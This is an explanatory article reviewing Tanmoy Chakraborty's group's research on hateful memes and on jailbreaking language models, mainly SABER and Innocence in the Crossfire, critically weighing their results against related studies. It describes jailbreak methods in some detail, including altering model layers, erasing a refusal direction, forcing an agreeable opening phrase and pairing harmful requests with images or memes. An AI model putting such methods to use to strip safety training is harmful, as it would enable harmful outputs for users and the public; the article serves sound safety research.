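# Tanmoy Chakraborty's research on safety alignment and jailbreaking of large language models

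## Who is Tanmoy Chakraborty, and what has his group studied about unsafe language models?

Tanmoy Chakraborty is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi who works on natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language. His research group has studied hate speech and harmful memes for years. In 2025 it also began publishing on the problem that people keep finding ways to make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer harmful requests, even though developers train the models to decline them.

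Chakraborty has been an associate professor of electrical engineering at IIT Delhi since September 2022, according to *Tanmoy Chakraborty*, a biography in his own words on the conference-talk site Underline. He founded and leads the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems (LCS2). ACM's *Dr. Tanmoy Chakraborty* also lists an affiliation with the institute's Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence. LCS2 describes two current projects, one on making language models efficient enough to run on everyday hardware and one on tools for mental health clinicians. Safety alignment is a small part of his published work. The bibliography page *Tanmoy Chakraborty* lists at least 345 papers by him since 2010, and two of the titles concern jailbreaking.

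### Refusals and jailbreaks

Suppose a library wants a chatbot that will discuss detective novels without revealing the murderer. A language model is first trained to predict text from a huge collection. At that stage it will name the murderer when a visitor asks, because many plot summaries in the collection do. *Safety alignment* is further training that makes the model decline unwanted requests like this one while still answering harmless ones, such as when the book came out.

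*SPIRIT* (2025), a paper on attacks against speech models, describes the usual order of that training. Developers first train the model on example answers, such as a polite refusal for "who killed the colonel?" and a date for "when did this come out?", until it produces similar replies. Then people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train the model towards the kind of reply people picked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a separate scoring model, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and trains the chatbot directly on the picked and rejected replies.

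A *refusal* is a reply that declines the user's request. A *jailbreak* is any method that gets a safety-aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks are possible because both stages of training only make some replies more likely than others, for the kinds of request the examples covered, rather than writing a rule into the model.

Attackers have different levels of access to a model. A library visitor can only type messages and read replies, so anything the visitor tries is a *black-box attack*. Someone with a copy of the model can read and change its internals, and an attack that uses this access is a *white-box attack*. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters (weights) of an *open-weight model*, so anyone can attempt a white-box attack on it. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders are limited to black-box attacks unless somebody steals the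 weights.

White-box researchers mostly study layers. A model processes the visitor's question in a few dozen successive steps, called *layers*, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the question's *internal representation* at that layer. Researchers can't read these numbers directly, but they can compare the lists. They give the model a hundred requests for endings and a hundred harmless questions, then check at which layer the two sets fall into separate clusters. If the sets overlap in early layers and separate in later ones, the model has computed something in between that distinguishes them. It is harder to tell whether this also produces the refusal, because requests for endings may differ from the other questions in length or wording too.

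The standard measure of a jailbreak is the *attack success rate*. Researchers send the model a fixed set of requests that it should refuse, and a second model, called a classifier, marks each reply 1 if it gives the forbidden answer and 0 if it does not. The rate is the average of these marks, so 30 forbidden answers in 200 replies give a rate of 15%.

The rate depends on the classifier as well as the attack. *SABER* (Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2025), the group's study of where refusal arises inside text models, used two public collections of harmful requests that come with different judges. HarmBench uses a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained for judging, while JailbreakBench prompts the larger, general-purpose Llama 3 to judge, so a rate of 60% on one is not equivalent to 60% on the other. The rate also doesn't measure whether the model still answers harmless questions properly after the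 attack, which takes separate tests.

### From hateful memes to jailbreaks

For most of its history, LCS2 studied unsafe text written by people. The group built systems to find hateful posts, explain them, or draft replies to them. By 2024 it was also studying how well large language models moderate content, in *Hate Personified*, a conference paper by Sarah Masud, Chakraborty and three others. The jailbreak papers study harmful text that the models themselves might write.

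*Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* (Hee, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field as it stood before that step. Three of the seven authors, including Chakraborty, were at IIT Delhi; the others worked in Singapore and at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The survey sorts research by medium (text, image, video, audio) and by four tasks: detecting hate speech, explaining why a post is hateful, removing bias from detectors, and writing counterspeech, which means non-aggressive replies that try to defuse hate speech. Text datasets contain up to 80,000 posts, while the three video datasets contain 300, 1,083 and 2,000 clips. There is also much less work on bias or explanation for video than for text and images.

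Hee and colleagues describe how hate speech detectors react to words rather than meaning, a problem that recurs in almost all of the group's later work. Earlier studies in the survey found that two widely used tweet datasets were biased against African American English, so detectors trained on them were more likely to label tweets in that dialect hateful. The studies also found that meme classifiers raise false alarms when a meme merely names a group. Detectors also miss implicit hate, because sarcasm or a cultural reference can convey an insult without any hateful word.

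In their survey's abstract, Hee and colleagues identify underrepresented languages and cultures as a research gap and call for solutions in low-resource settings. That is a fair description of the field, but they did not measure the gap. They excluded multilingual hate speech from their scope and left out studies with a narrow regional or multilingual focus. Their proposal on "low-resource" hate speech is mainly about transferring knowledge from text, where data is plentiful, to other media where data is scarce, with transfer between languages as the precedent. They separately propose datasets with regional cultural information. The survey is therefore evidence that they regard low-resource languages as neglected, but it provides little information about how much worse moderation works in, for example, Bengali than in English.

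Hateful memes are hard to detect by looking for particular words, since a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hateful together. Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024), in *SAFE-MEME*, built two datasets to address this problem. One of them, MHS, holds 3,343 memes from Google Images, Instagram and Reddit, split almost evenly between explicit hate, implicit hate and benign content. Annotators also described each picture and wrote questions and answers about it, and much of this work was correcting errors. For one picture, an off-the-shelf vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text) produced a description of people farming by a river. In the corrected description, the picture shows forced labour, with people of colour under the control of a white man.

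MHS-Con is a stress test of 1,238 memes. Each picture appears with three captions, one that makes the meme explicitly hateful, one that makes it implicitly hateful and one that makes it benign. The researchers took roughly 70 memes per category from MHS, had a language model paraphrase their text, and put the paraphrased text on new pictures.

In their question-and-answer method, SAFE-MEME-QA, a small model generates a list of questions from the caption and picture, such as which group the meme could be targeting and what stereotype it implies. Another model answers each question using the picture, and a simple text-matching rule determines the verdict from the answers. The alternative, SAFE-MEME-H, describes the picture, classifies the meme as hateful or not, and then classifies any hate as implicit or explicit.

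In the first version of the paper, Nandi and colleagues reported that the question-and-answer method beat existing systems by about 5% on MHS and 4% on MHS-Con. The revised version has new comparisons and different margins. Its main measure is macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and misses and weights the three categories equally.

| System | MHS | MHS-Con |
| --- | --- | --- |
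| T5-large (reads the caption only) | 0.45 | 0.579 |
| Hate-clipper, concat version | 0.52 | 0.554 |
| Hate-clipper, align-concat version | 0.51 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.652 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.658 |
| SAFE-MEME-QA | 0.54 | 0.619 |
| SAFE-MEME-H | 0.55 | 0.498 |

On MHS, the question-and-answer method now leads Hate-clipper, an earlier meme classifier and the best open-source competitor, by 2 points, and SAFE-MEME-H leads it by 3. The test set has 805 memes, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and these leads are weak evidence of a better method. On MHS-Con, the paper reports a lead of 4.7 points over Hate-clipper, which it treats as the best open-source system. But T5-large is also open-source and scores higher than Hate-clipper there, which reduces the lead to 4 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 score higher than both SAFE-MEME methods on the stress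 test.

T5-large's score is notable because the model never sees the picture. The design of MHS-Con explains the score. Each picture appears under all three labels, so the picture alone cannot determine the label, but the caption often can. In MHS-Con, 64% of memes contain explicitly hateful wording or name a demographic group, compared with 32.4% in MHS, and T5-large classifies 85.8% of those MHS-Con memes correctly. Relying on such words also leads to errors. About 96% of the benign memes that T5-large wrongly marked as implicit hate mention a target group or a hate-related keyword. Spotting words therefore helps to a fair degree on a test meant to require reasoning across picture and text, so the 4-point lead measures such reasoning less directly than it appears to.

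Comparisons between the group's own variants are more informative about the method. The variant that wrote the questions first and then answered them one at a time scored 0.539 on MHS. The score fell to 0.478 when the system also had to generate a description of the picture and work from that, and to 0.425 when it produced all the questions and answers at once from the description. Breaking up the task seems to help, but the machine-written description seems to lower the score, perhaps because mistakes in it carry over into every later step.

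On MHS, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were usually right when they labelled a meme explicitly hateful, but they missed 42% and 56% of such memes, respectively. They overused the implicit hate label, and more than two thirds of the memes they gave it to were not implicitly hateful. In the paper's one comment on safety alignment, Nandi and colleagues suggest that the caution about explicit hate may come from alignment training meant to stop models from refusing too much, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

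Seven months later, Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty (2025) used harmful memes in *Innocence in the Crossfire*, which studied whether images make vision-language models easier to jailbreak. They chose harmful memes as one class of image because their toxicity is implicit and depends on context, and took them from a dataset released by Facebook rather than from MHS. The paper is still clearly connected to the earlier work, as Palash Nandi is an author of the survey, *SAFE-MEME* and both jailbreak papers, and the same Indian research grant appears in the acknowledgements of the survey and *Innocence in the Crossfire*.

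### The papers since 2023

The table lists the main papers and their authors. Venues come from the bibliography page and, for *SABER*, from the conference's record. The full author list of the 2023 meme paper is on the ACL Anthology's author page, *Tanmoy Chakraborty*. Where the table lists only one name, it is the first author's, taken from Underline.

| Date | Paper | Authors | Venue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
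| 2023 | *Characterizing the Entities in Harmful Memes* | Sharma, Kulkarni, Suresh, Mathur, Nakov, Akhtar, Chakraborty | EACL |
| 2023 | *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* | Garg, Masud, Suresh, Chakraborty | ACM Computing Surveys |
| 2024 | *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* | Masud and four others | Findings of EACL |
| 2024 | *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation* | Hengle and five others | NAACL |
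| 2024 | *MemeMQA* | Agarwal and three others | Findings of ACL |
| 2024 | *Tox-BART* | Yadav and four others | Findings of ACL |
| 2024 | *Hate Personified* | Masud and four others | EMNLP |
| 2024 | *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* | Hee, Sharma, Cao, Nandi, Nakov, Chakraborty, Lee | Findings of EMNLP |
| December 2024 | *SAFE-MEME* | Nandi, Sharma, Chakraborty | Preprint |
| July 2025 | *Innocence in the Crossfire* | Nandi, Joshi, Chakraborty | Preprint |
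| November 2025 | *SABER* | Joshi, Nandi, Chakraborty | EMNLP, main conference |

The bibliography also has counterspeech papers at ACL in 2023 and 2025, and two journal articles from 2024 on hostile posts in Hindi and on multilingual hate speech. Only the last two rows of the table are about bypassing language models' refusals. The bibliography lists *Innocence in the Crossfire* only as a July 2025 preprint. LCS2 did not announce another jailbreak paper in the news items it posted between October 2025 and February 2026.

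Some safety research is easy to misattribute to Chakraborty. He co-edited the EMNLP 2025 proceedings, so his name is attached to the whole volume, including many safety papers he did not help write. SafeInfer and Soteria, two methods for making language models safer, come from a different group, around Animesh Mukherjee at IIT Kharagpur, where Chakraborty received his doctorate in 2015.

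## Where inside a language model does refusal of harmful requests arise?

Joshi and colleagues concluded in *SABER* that refusal depends mainly on a model's middle-to-late layers. They compared how each layer represents harmful and harmless requests, then used a white-box attack to alter the internals of open-weight models so that they refused less. The attack clearly worked on the two models that had refused reliably before it. The evidence that refusal depends mainly on the middle-to-late layers is weaker, and later research suggests that models recognise harm and produce refusals through partly separate processes.

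### Measuring where requests diverge

The researchers took 41 harmful requests from HarmBench and 41 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The harmful requests include one for a Twitter thread claiming that vaccines cause autism, and the ordinary ones include one for an explanation of a sorting algorithm. At each layer, the researchers recorded the internal representation at the last position of every request. They then paired each harmful request with each ordinary one and averaged the *cosine dissimilarity* of the 1,681 pairs.

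Cosine dissimilarity depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, not on their overall size. Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an early layer represents a harmful request as (3, 4) and an ordinary one as (6, 8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The lists have lengths √(3² + 4²) = 5 and √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the cosine of the angle between them is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1. The dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine, which is 0 here because the lists point the same way. If a later layer represents the requests as (3, 4) and (5, 0), the cosine is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6 and the dissimilarity is 0.4.

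Joshi and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. In all four, the average dissimilarity rose mostly in the middle layers and peaked in the middle-to-late ones. They inferred that safety mechanisms are most prevalent there.

The peak in divergence in the middle-to-late layers does not show that refusal arises there, since the two sets of requests also differ in subject and style. The researchers also did not measure how much pairs of ordinary requests diverge. If a question about sorting algorithms and one about data privacy also diverge most in those layers, the peak may have little to do with safety. Pairs with nearly the same wording, one harmful and one harmless, would remove much of this problem. Even then, refusal might be determined several layers after the model detects that a request is harmful.

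The attack fits the claim poorly. In every model, the most effective alteration was in the first third of the network, although the paper describes those for Llama 2 as middle-to-late. This doesn't refute the claim, because changing an early layer affects every layer after it. For the same reason, a successful change at one point shows only that refusal depends on something at or after that point.

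Joshi and colleagues separately disabled between one and seven randomly chosen layers in the region they had identified, using the two Llama 2 models without the attack. A larger model sorted the replies into answers, refusals and irrelevant output. As the researchers disabled more layers, refusals fell and irrelevant output rose. The drop in refusals may reflect general damage, since a model that can no longer write a relevant reply can't write a relevant refusal either. Disabling the same number of layers elsewhere in the network would have helped test this explanation, but the paper reports no such control.

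### Recognising harm and refusing

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had already traced refusal to a pattern in the representations. They subtracted the average representation of harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is a *direction*, a particular way of changing the whole list of numbers that makes up a representation. In 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

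This is better evidence than divergence alone, because changing the direction changed refusal. It is compatible with *SABER*, since a single direction could matter more at some layers than at others. But Arditi and colleagues found their direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, so it may encode harm rather than refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in a model's representations. Pushing representations along a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along a refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing their judgement of the instruction's harmfulness. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), they found the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction just after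 it. Joshi and colleagues also measured at the last position of the input, so their curve may reflect refusal more than a measurement at an earlier position would, but it still can't show how much of the divergence is refusal and how much is harmfulness.

Later studies mostly support the separation. According to *HARC* (2026), the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) covers a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. The gap between refused and answered requests along the harm direction was largest in that model's middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer (cosine at most 0.10) and grew about 37-fold from an early layer to the last. The angle is stronger evidence than the growth, because representations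 generally grow with depth anyway.

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) ran something close to a cleaner version of *SABER*'s layer-disabling check. They studied a model built to skip layers to save computation, so it can still write coherent replies when it does. Halfway through the network, a simple classifier could already separate harmful from harmless requests. Given one of each, it would rank the harmful one higher about 95% of the time. Yet out of 200 harmful requests, the model answered 62 that a similar classifier a few layers later had marked as harmful.

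Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer ran. Skipping one turned a refusal into a harmful answer in 6 of 176 cases, and running a layer that the model would have skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. A single later layer can therefore change the outcome after harm is already detectable, but it rarely does. Some layers matter much more than others. When the model ran one extra layer while reading the prompt, harmful answers fell from 50.0% to 21.9% if that layer was either of two just past the midpoint, but did not change if it was the last layer.

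Another approach tests which weights are enough to create refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-aligned models into matching models without that safety training. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP part, which transforms the numbers at each position. In one pair of models, copying all the MLP weights restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful requests each, while copying the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10.

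When Zong and colleagues added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, the same block, roughly a third of the way into the network, came first in all six searches. This block is close to where *SABER*'s alterations worked best, but earlier than the region that paper emphasises. Results for whole layers were less consistent. In a Llama pair, copying the first half of the network restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals on three sets, while copying the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. In the other pair, the second half did at least as well as the first on every set. Adding more aligned blocks also sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks don't each contribute a fixed amount.

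Refusal may not arise at a fixed location inside a model. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, disturbed representations at different layers and found that the most vulnerable layer was unstable and even changed after training meant to make the model more robust. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal direction transfers between models with different architectures, but that where researchers must read it depends on the architecture.

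Refusal may not be a single mechanism either. *Minionese* describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions for them. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. But pushing a model along any of these directions has a similar effect, which suggests a shared core. *SABER*'s broad claim that depth matters fits most of this work, but its measurements don't establish that refusal arises in the middle-to-late layers.

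### How much did the internal change add?

Joshi and colleagues chose their alterations using the 41 harmful requests and tested them on 159 others from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent. A *system prompt* contains instructions that a developer places before the user's message, and Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. The strongest earlier attacks in the paper's comparison were GCG and AutoDAN, which both search automatically for wording that gets past a model's safety training.

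| Model | Best earlier attack in *SABER*'s comparison | Arditi and colleagues, no system prompt | Arditi and colleagues, default system prompt | *SABER*, no system prompt | *SABER*, default system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.5 (GCG) | 79.9 | 22.6 | 85.5 | 62.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.0 (GCG) | 61.0 | 6.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0 (GCG) | – | – | 93.1 | 93.7 |
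| Mistral 7B | 93.0 (AutoDAN) | – | – | 93.1 | – |

In the abstract, Joshi and colleagues report "an improvement of 51%" over GCG. This is the difference in percentage points between their method's 85.5% and GCG's 34.5% on Llama 2 7B, the model with the largest lead of the four. The lead is 38.7 points on Llama 2 13B, 3.1 on Vicuna and 0.1 on Mistral.

Without any attack, Vicuna and Mistral already answered 79% and 78% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, so *SABER* had little refusal to remove. It raised these rates to 93% and 90%. The Llama 2 models are a much better test because they answered 0% (7B) and 2% (13B) of the same requests before the attack. Afterward, they answered 91% and 83%.

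The 51-point gap also mixes two conditions, because it compares *SABER* without the system prompt to earlier attacks with it. When both use the system prompt, *SABER* leads GCG by 28.4 points on Llama 2 7B and 20.4 on 13B. Joshi and colleagues argue that the system prompt is less relevant for white-box attacks, since an attacker who has the weights can leave it out. That is a good reason to report results without it, but a fair comparison requires running the other attacks without it too.

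*SABER*'s results table omits its most relevant competitor, Arditi and colleagues' method of removing the refusal direction, which they tested on the same 159 requests. Without a system prompt, *SABER* leads that method by 5.6 points on Llama 2 7B and 5.7 on 13B, or about nine requests on each. Each method's rate has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so the lead could be chance. With the system prompt, *SABER* leads by about 40 points on both models, far too much to be chance.

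Besides changing the model internally, the attack forced each reply to begin with an agreeable phrase, which may explain part of that lead. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a forced opening alone cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 24% in a 7B model and from 100% to 15% in a 14B one. Neither was a Llama 2 model, so the effect on *SABER*'s main results could be smaller or larger.

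*SABER*'s results leave unclear how much of its success came from the forced opening phrase. On the 41 validation requests, even the mildest version of the alteration had a success rate of 65.9% on Llama 2 7B, which could mean that the phrase was responsible for much of the effect. But one variant of the alteration reached only 2.4% on that model while the text remained fluent. If that variant used the same phrase, the phrase alone can't have had much effect. *SABER* lacks a test of the forced opening on an unaltered Llama 2 with no system prompt. *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), excluded forced openings from its tests to measure weaknesses in the model's own behaviour.

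The success rate on Llama 2 13B also fell from 95.1% on the validation set to 66.7% on the test set. The researchers may have fitted the alteration too closely to 41 requests, but HarmBench judges the two sets with different classifiers, which could explain some of the drop.

### Damage to the altered models

Joshi and colleagues report that the attack barely changed the *perplexity* of the replies, raising the average across the four models from 7.3 to 7.4. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case Llama 2 13B, which scored the start of each reply. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if choosing among 8 equally likely options.

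Perplexity changed more on individual models than on average, because it rose on some and fell on others. It fell from 8.8 to 7.3 on Llama 2 7B and from 8.4 to 7.1 on Llama 2 13B, but rose from 4.7 to 6.9 on Vicuna and from 7.3 to 8.4 on Mistral. Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a reply is correct, since a false statement can be fluent.

The results were worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 46.37 to 32.49. Guessing among the four options would score about 25, so the altered model lost roughly two-thirds of its lead over guessing. The other models lost less, with Llama 2 13B falling by 7.78 points, Vicuna by 5.09 and Mistral by 1.45.

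The paper reports that Llama 2 7B lost an average of 5.93 points across six tests. That average offsets losses of 13.88, 13.41, 7.16, 4.42 and 3.87 points on five tests with a gain of 7.19 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The five losses alone average 8.5 points. The paper also scores TruthfulQA by word overlap with reference answers and the other tests by accuracy, so the combined average has no clear meaning. Joshi and colleagues do acknowledge a "notable adverse impact on reasoning ability" among their limitations.

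This affects how dangerous the altered model is. The classifier may count a wrong technical answer as a successful attack, so a model that has lost much of its knowledge could have a high attack success rate and still give poor help with anything difficult.

### Open-weight models now

*SABER* covers models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and Joshi and colleagues leave its effect on larger ones as an open question. The largest open-weight models are now many times bigger, and many use the mixture-of-experts design, which *SABER* did not test. Its exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to results on current models. The general weakness is more likely to exist in them too, since Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by changing the internals of models with up to 72 billion parameters.

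Before *SABER*, white-box attackers could also remove safety alignment by training a model further. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which a few harmful examples were enough. *SABER* needs no further training, and finding a suitable alteration for Llama 2 7B took about 41 minutes on one processor, compared with 33.8 hours for GCG. Its main practical addition is therefore an attack that needs less computation. Once developers have released a model's weights, they can't force anyone to use a corrected version, so any defence has to be in the weights from the start.

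Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) attempt such a defence in *Addition by Subtraction*. They identify the small set of units that a model's refusals depend on most, gradually switch these off, and retrain the model to refuse without them. Across four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, this made attacks on individual units and on the refusal direction much less effective, cutting the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%. They did not test *SABER*'s type of alteration, and they exclude attackers who retrain the model, although anyone with the weights can attempt that too.

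## Does adding an image make a model less likely to refuse?

Adding an image makes some models much less likely to refuse, but it makes little difference to others and can even make refusal more likely. In *Innocence in the Crossfire*, Nandi and colleagues studied images as a way to jailbreak vision-language models, but they did not measure how often their models answered the same requests without an image. Their results can show whether one kind of image is more dangerous than another, but other studies are needed to show whether adding an image matters at all.

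### What the study tested

A language model handles text as a sequence of lists of numbers, one for each word or part of a word. To add an image, a vision-language model passes it through a vision encoder, a separate network that turns it into numbers describing its visual features. A small connecting component converts these into the kind of lists the language model uses for words, and the system inserts them into the sequence next to the user's question. The language model then processes the image and text through the same layers. If it learned to refuse from text alone, it may refuse less reliably when the input includes an image.

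Nandi and colleagues tested three open-weight models: LLaVA-1.5 7B (built on Vicuna), LLaVA-1.6 7B (built on Mistral) and MiniGPT4. They drew 200 random questions from BeaverTails, a public safety research dataset that also contains innocent questions, such as one about the fastest transport in 2050. Three annotators rated each question's toxicity, and the 100 with the highest average ratings were kept. The researchers paired these with harmless pictures of animals, birds and flowers, toxic pictures of things like violence, drugs and firearms, or hateful memes about groups such as women and disabled people. The reported rates are averages over ten runs.

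An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of 13 stock refusal phrases and a *guard model*, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, labeled it unsafe. The guard model filters out replies that are harmless or make no sense. But this means that a failed attack isn't always a refusal, because an attack also fails if the model rambles about the red panda. The phrase check probably misses some successes, since one of the phrases is "It is important", which can easily appear in a reply that answers the request.

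### Harmless pictures, toxic pictures and memes

In the plainest setup, each request came with an image and nothing else. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Harmless pictures | Toxic pictures | Hateful memes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA with Vicuna | 21 | 39 | 36 |
| LLaVA with Mistral | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| MiniGPT4 | 25 | 26 | 23 |

On LLaVA with Vicuna, toxic pictures raised the rate by 18 points over harmless pictures of birds and flowers, and memes raised it by 15. With 100 requests, the standard error of each difference is at most about 6 points, so the effect is probably real. On the other two models, the kind of image hardly mattered. Nandi and colleagues conclude that memes can be as effective as toxic pictures. This is true of all three models, but on those two, memes were also no more effective than harmless pictures.

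Every setup includes an image. The researchers gave the models text alone only to plot internal representations, and in that case they cut off the output after one word or word fragment. The 21% for harmless pictures could therefore be higher or lower than the rate without a picture.

Nandi and colleagues also tested whether three features of the prompt, and a white-box change to the models' internals, raised the success rate. They report that the internal change added 18 points on LLaVA with Vicuna, 55 on LLaVA with Mistral and 26 on MiniGPT4, but these are the largest gains among the 36 combinations of prompt and image type they tried on each model. The average gains across all 36 are about 3, 22 and 4 points. The change lowered the rate in 13 combinations on LLaVA with Vicuna and 11 on MiniGPT4, so it raised the rate consistently only on LLaVA with Mistral.

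The paper's abstract also states that each prompt feature can cause a jailbreak on its own. One feature came in two versions, so each model had four single-feature tests for each of the three kinds of image, or 12 in total. Without the internal change, a single feature raised the success rate in all 12 tests on LLaVA with Vicuna and in 11 of 12 on MiniGPT4. On LLaVA with Mistral, it raised the rate in only 3 tests and lowered it in 7.

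The text and tables disagree in several places. The text gives one rate as rising from 0.21 to 0.47, but in the table it rises by 47 points, to 0.68. The text also attributes an 8-point loss to harmless images, but the table lists it under memes. One "average" gain of 22 points is actually the sum of the changes on the three models, and the average is 7.3. Another average, printed as 12.33 points for memes, should be 1.7. The individual rates are a better guide to the results than the averages.

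### Comparing with text alone

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, made the missing comparison on closely related models. Their benchmark, MemeSafetyBench, has 50,430 instances, each pairing a real meme with an instruction that a language model wrote to suit it. About 46,600 of the instructions are harmful, such as requests for scam emails or fake news. They gave each model the instruction alone, with the meme, and with the meme after a short exchange in which the model described it. The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful instructions that a guard model judged harmful.

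| Model | Text only | With meme | With meme, in conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.1 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B (Mistral) | 56.4 | 68.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.1 | 50.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 6.9 | 16.3 | 11.7 |

Adding a meme increased harmful replies and reduced refusals on all 14 models tested. Conversation lowered the rate of harmful replies on 13 models compared with showing the meme and instruction together, but the rate stayed above the text-only level on all 14.

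Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that even a blank image raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 7B by 28 points. So a substantial part of the 21% that Nandi and colleagues measured on this model with harmless pictures may come simply from including a picture.

The two meme studies report very different results for LLaVA with Mistral. Nandi and colleagues report a success rate of 9% with memes, while Lee and colleagues report harmful replies in 68.5% of cases and refusals in only 16.1%. The studies used different requests and judges, which could explain some of the gap. But if the model refuses as rarely as Lee and colleagues found, many of the failed attacks in the first study probably produced replies that the guard model classified as safe, not refusals. That would also help explain why this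 model behaved so differently from the other two when the prompt changed.

Lee and colleagues also compared memes with the artificial images that most safety benchmarks use. Across five models and 514 instructions, the average rate of harmful replies was 31.6% with no image, 51.2% with synthetic pictures, 54.2% with synthetic pictures that included harmful text, and 59.0% with memes. The gap between the last two figures is weak evidence that memes are inherently more dangerous, because each instruction was written for its own meme, while the synthetic picture was picked at random from a matching category. Wei and colleagues list a closer match between image and text among the factors that make jailbreaks more likely, so the memes had an advantage. A fairer test would use synthetic pictures made for each instruction.

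### Newer models

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on 472 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of five of these models refused, so here a higher number is safer.

| Model | Text only | Harmful image | Harmless photo | Blank image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 90.9 | 85.2 |
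| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 |

For seven of the ten models, a harmful image changed the refusal rate by 5 points or less. It lowered refusal by 14 points on Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 11 on GLM-4.1V, and raised it by 10 on Qwen3-VL 2B.

Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refuse as text, so their results are weak evidence about requests nearer the borderline, where an image might change the decision more easily. For example, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which is in both studies, refused only 74.8% of the MemeSafetyBench instructions without memes, and adding memes cut that to 39.1%.

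In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to harmless questions on sensitive topics such as privacy and self-harm. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but did not rise on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the blank image was added on Claude, the share of harmful requests it answered also fell from 18% to zero.

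A blank image had the opposite effect on two open-weight models, raising the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 81% on Pixtral 12B and by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The image contained no information about the request, so the direction of the effect must depend on the model. The effect doesn't seem to reflect a sensible judgement of risk either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one.

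The LLaVA results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how other models behave. *Innocence in the Crossfire* covers two LLaVA models and MiniGPT4. Three other studies found that images greatly increase harmful answers from the first LLaVA.

### Does a picture hide the harm in a request?

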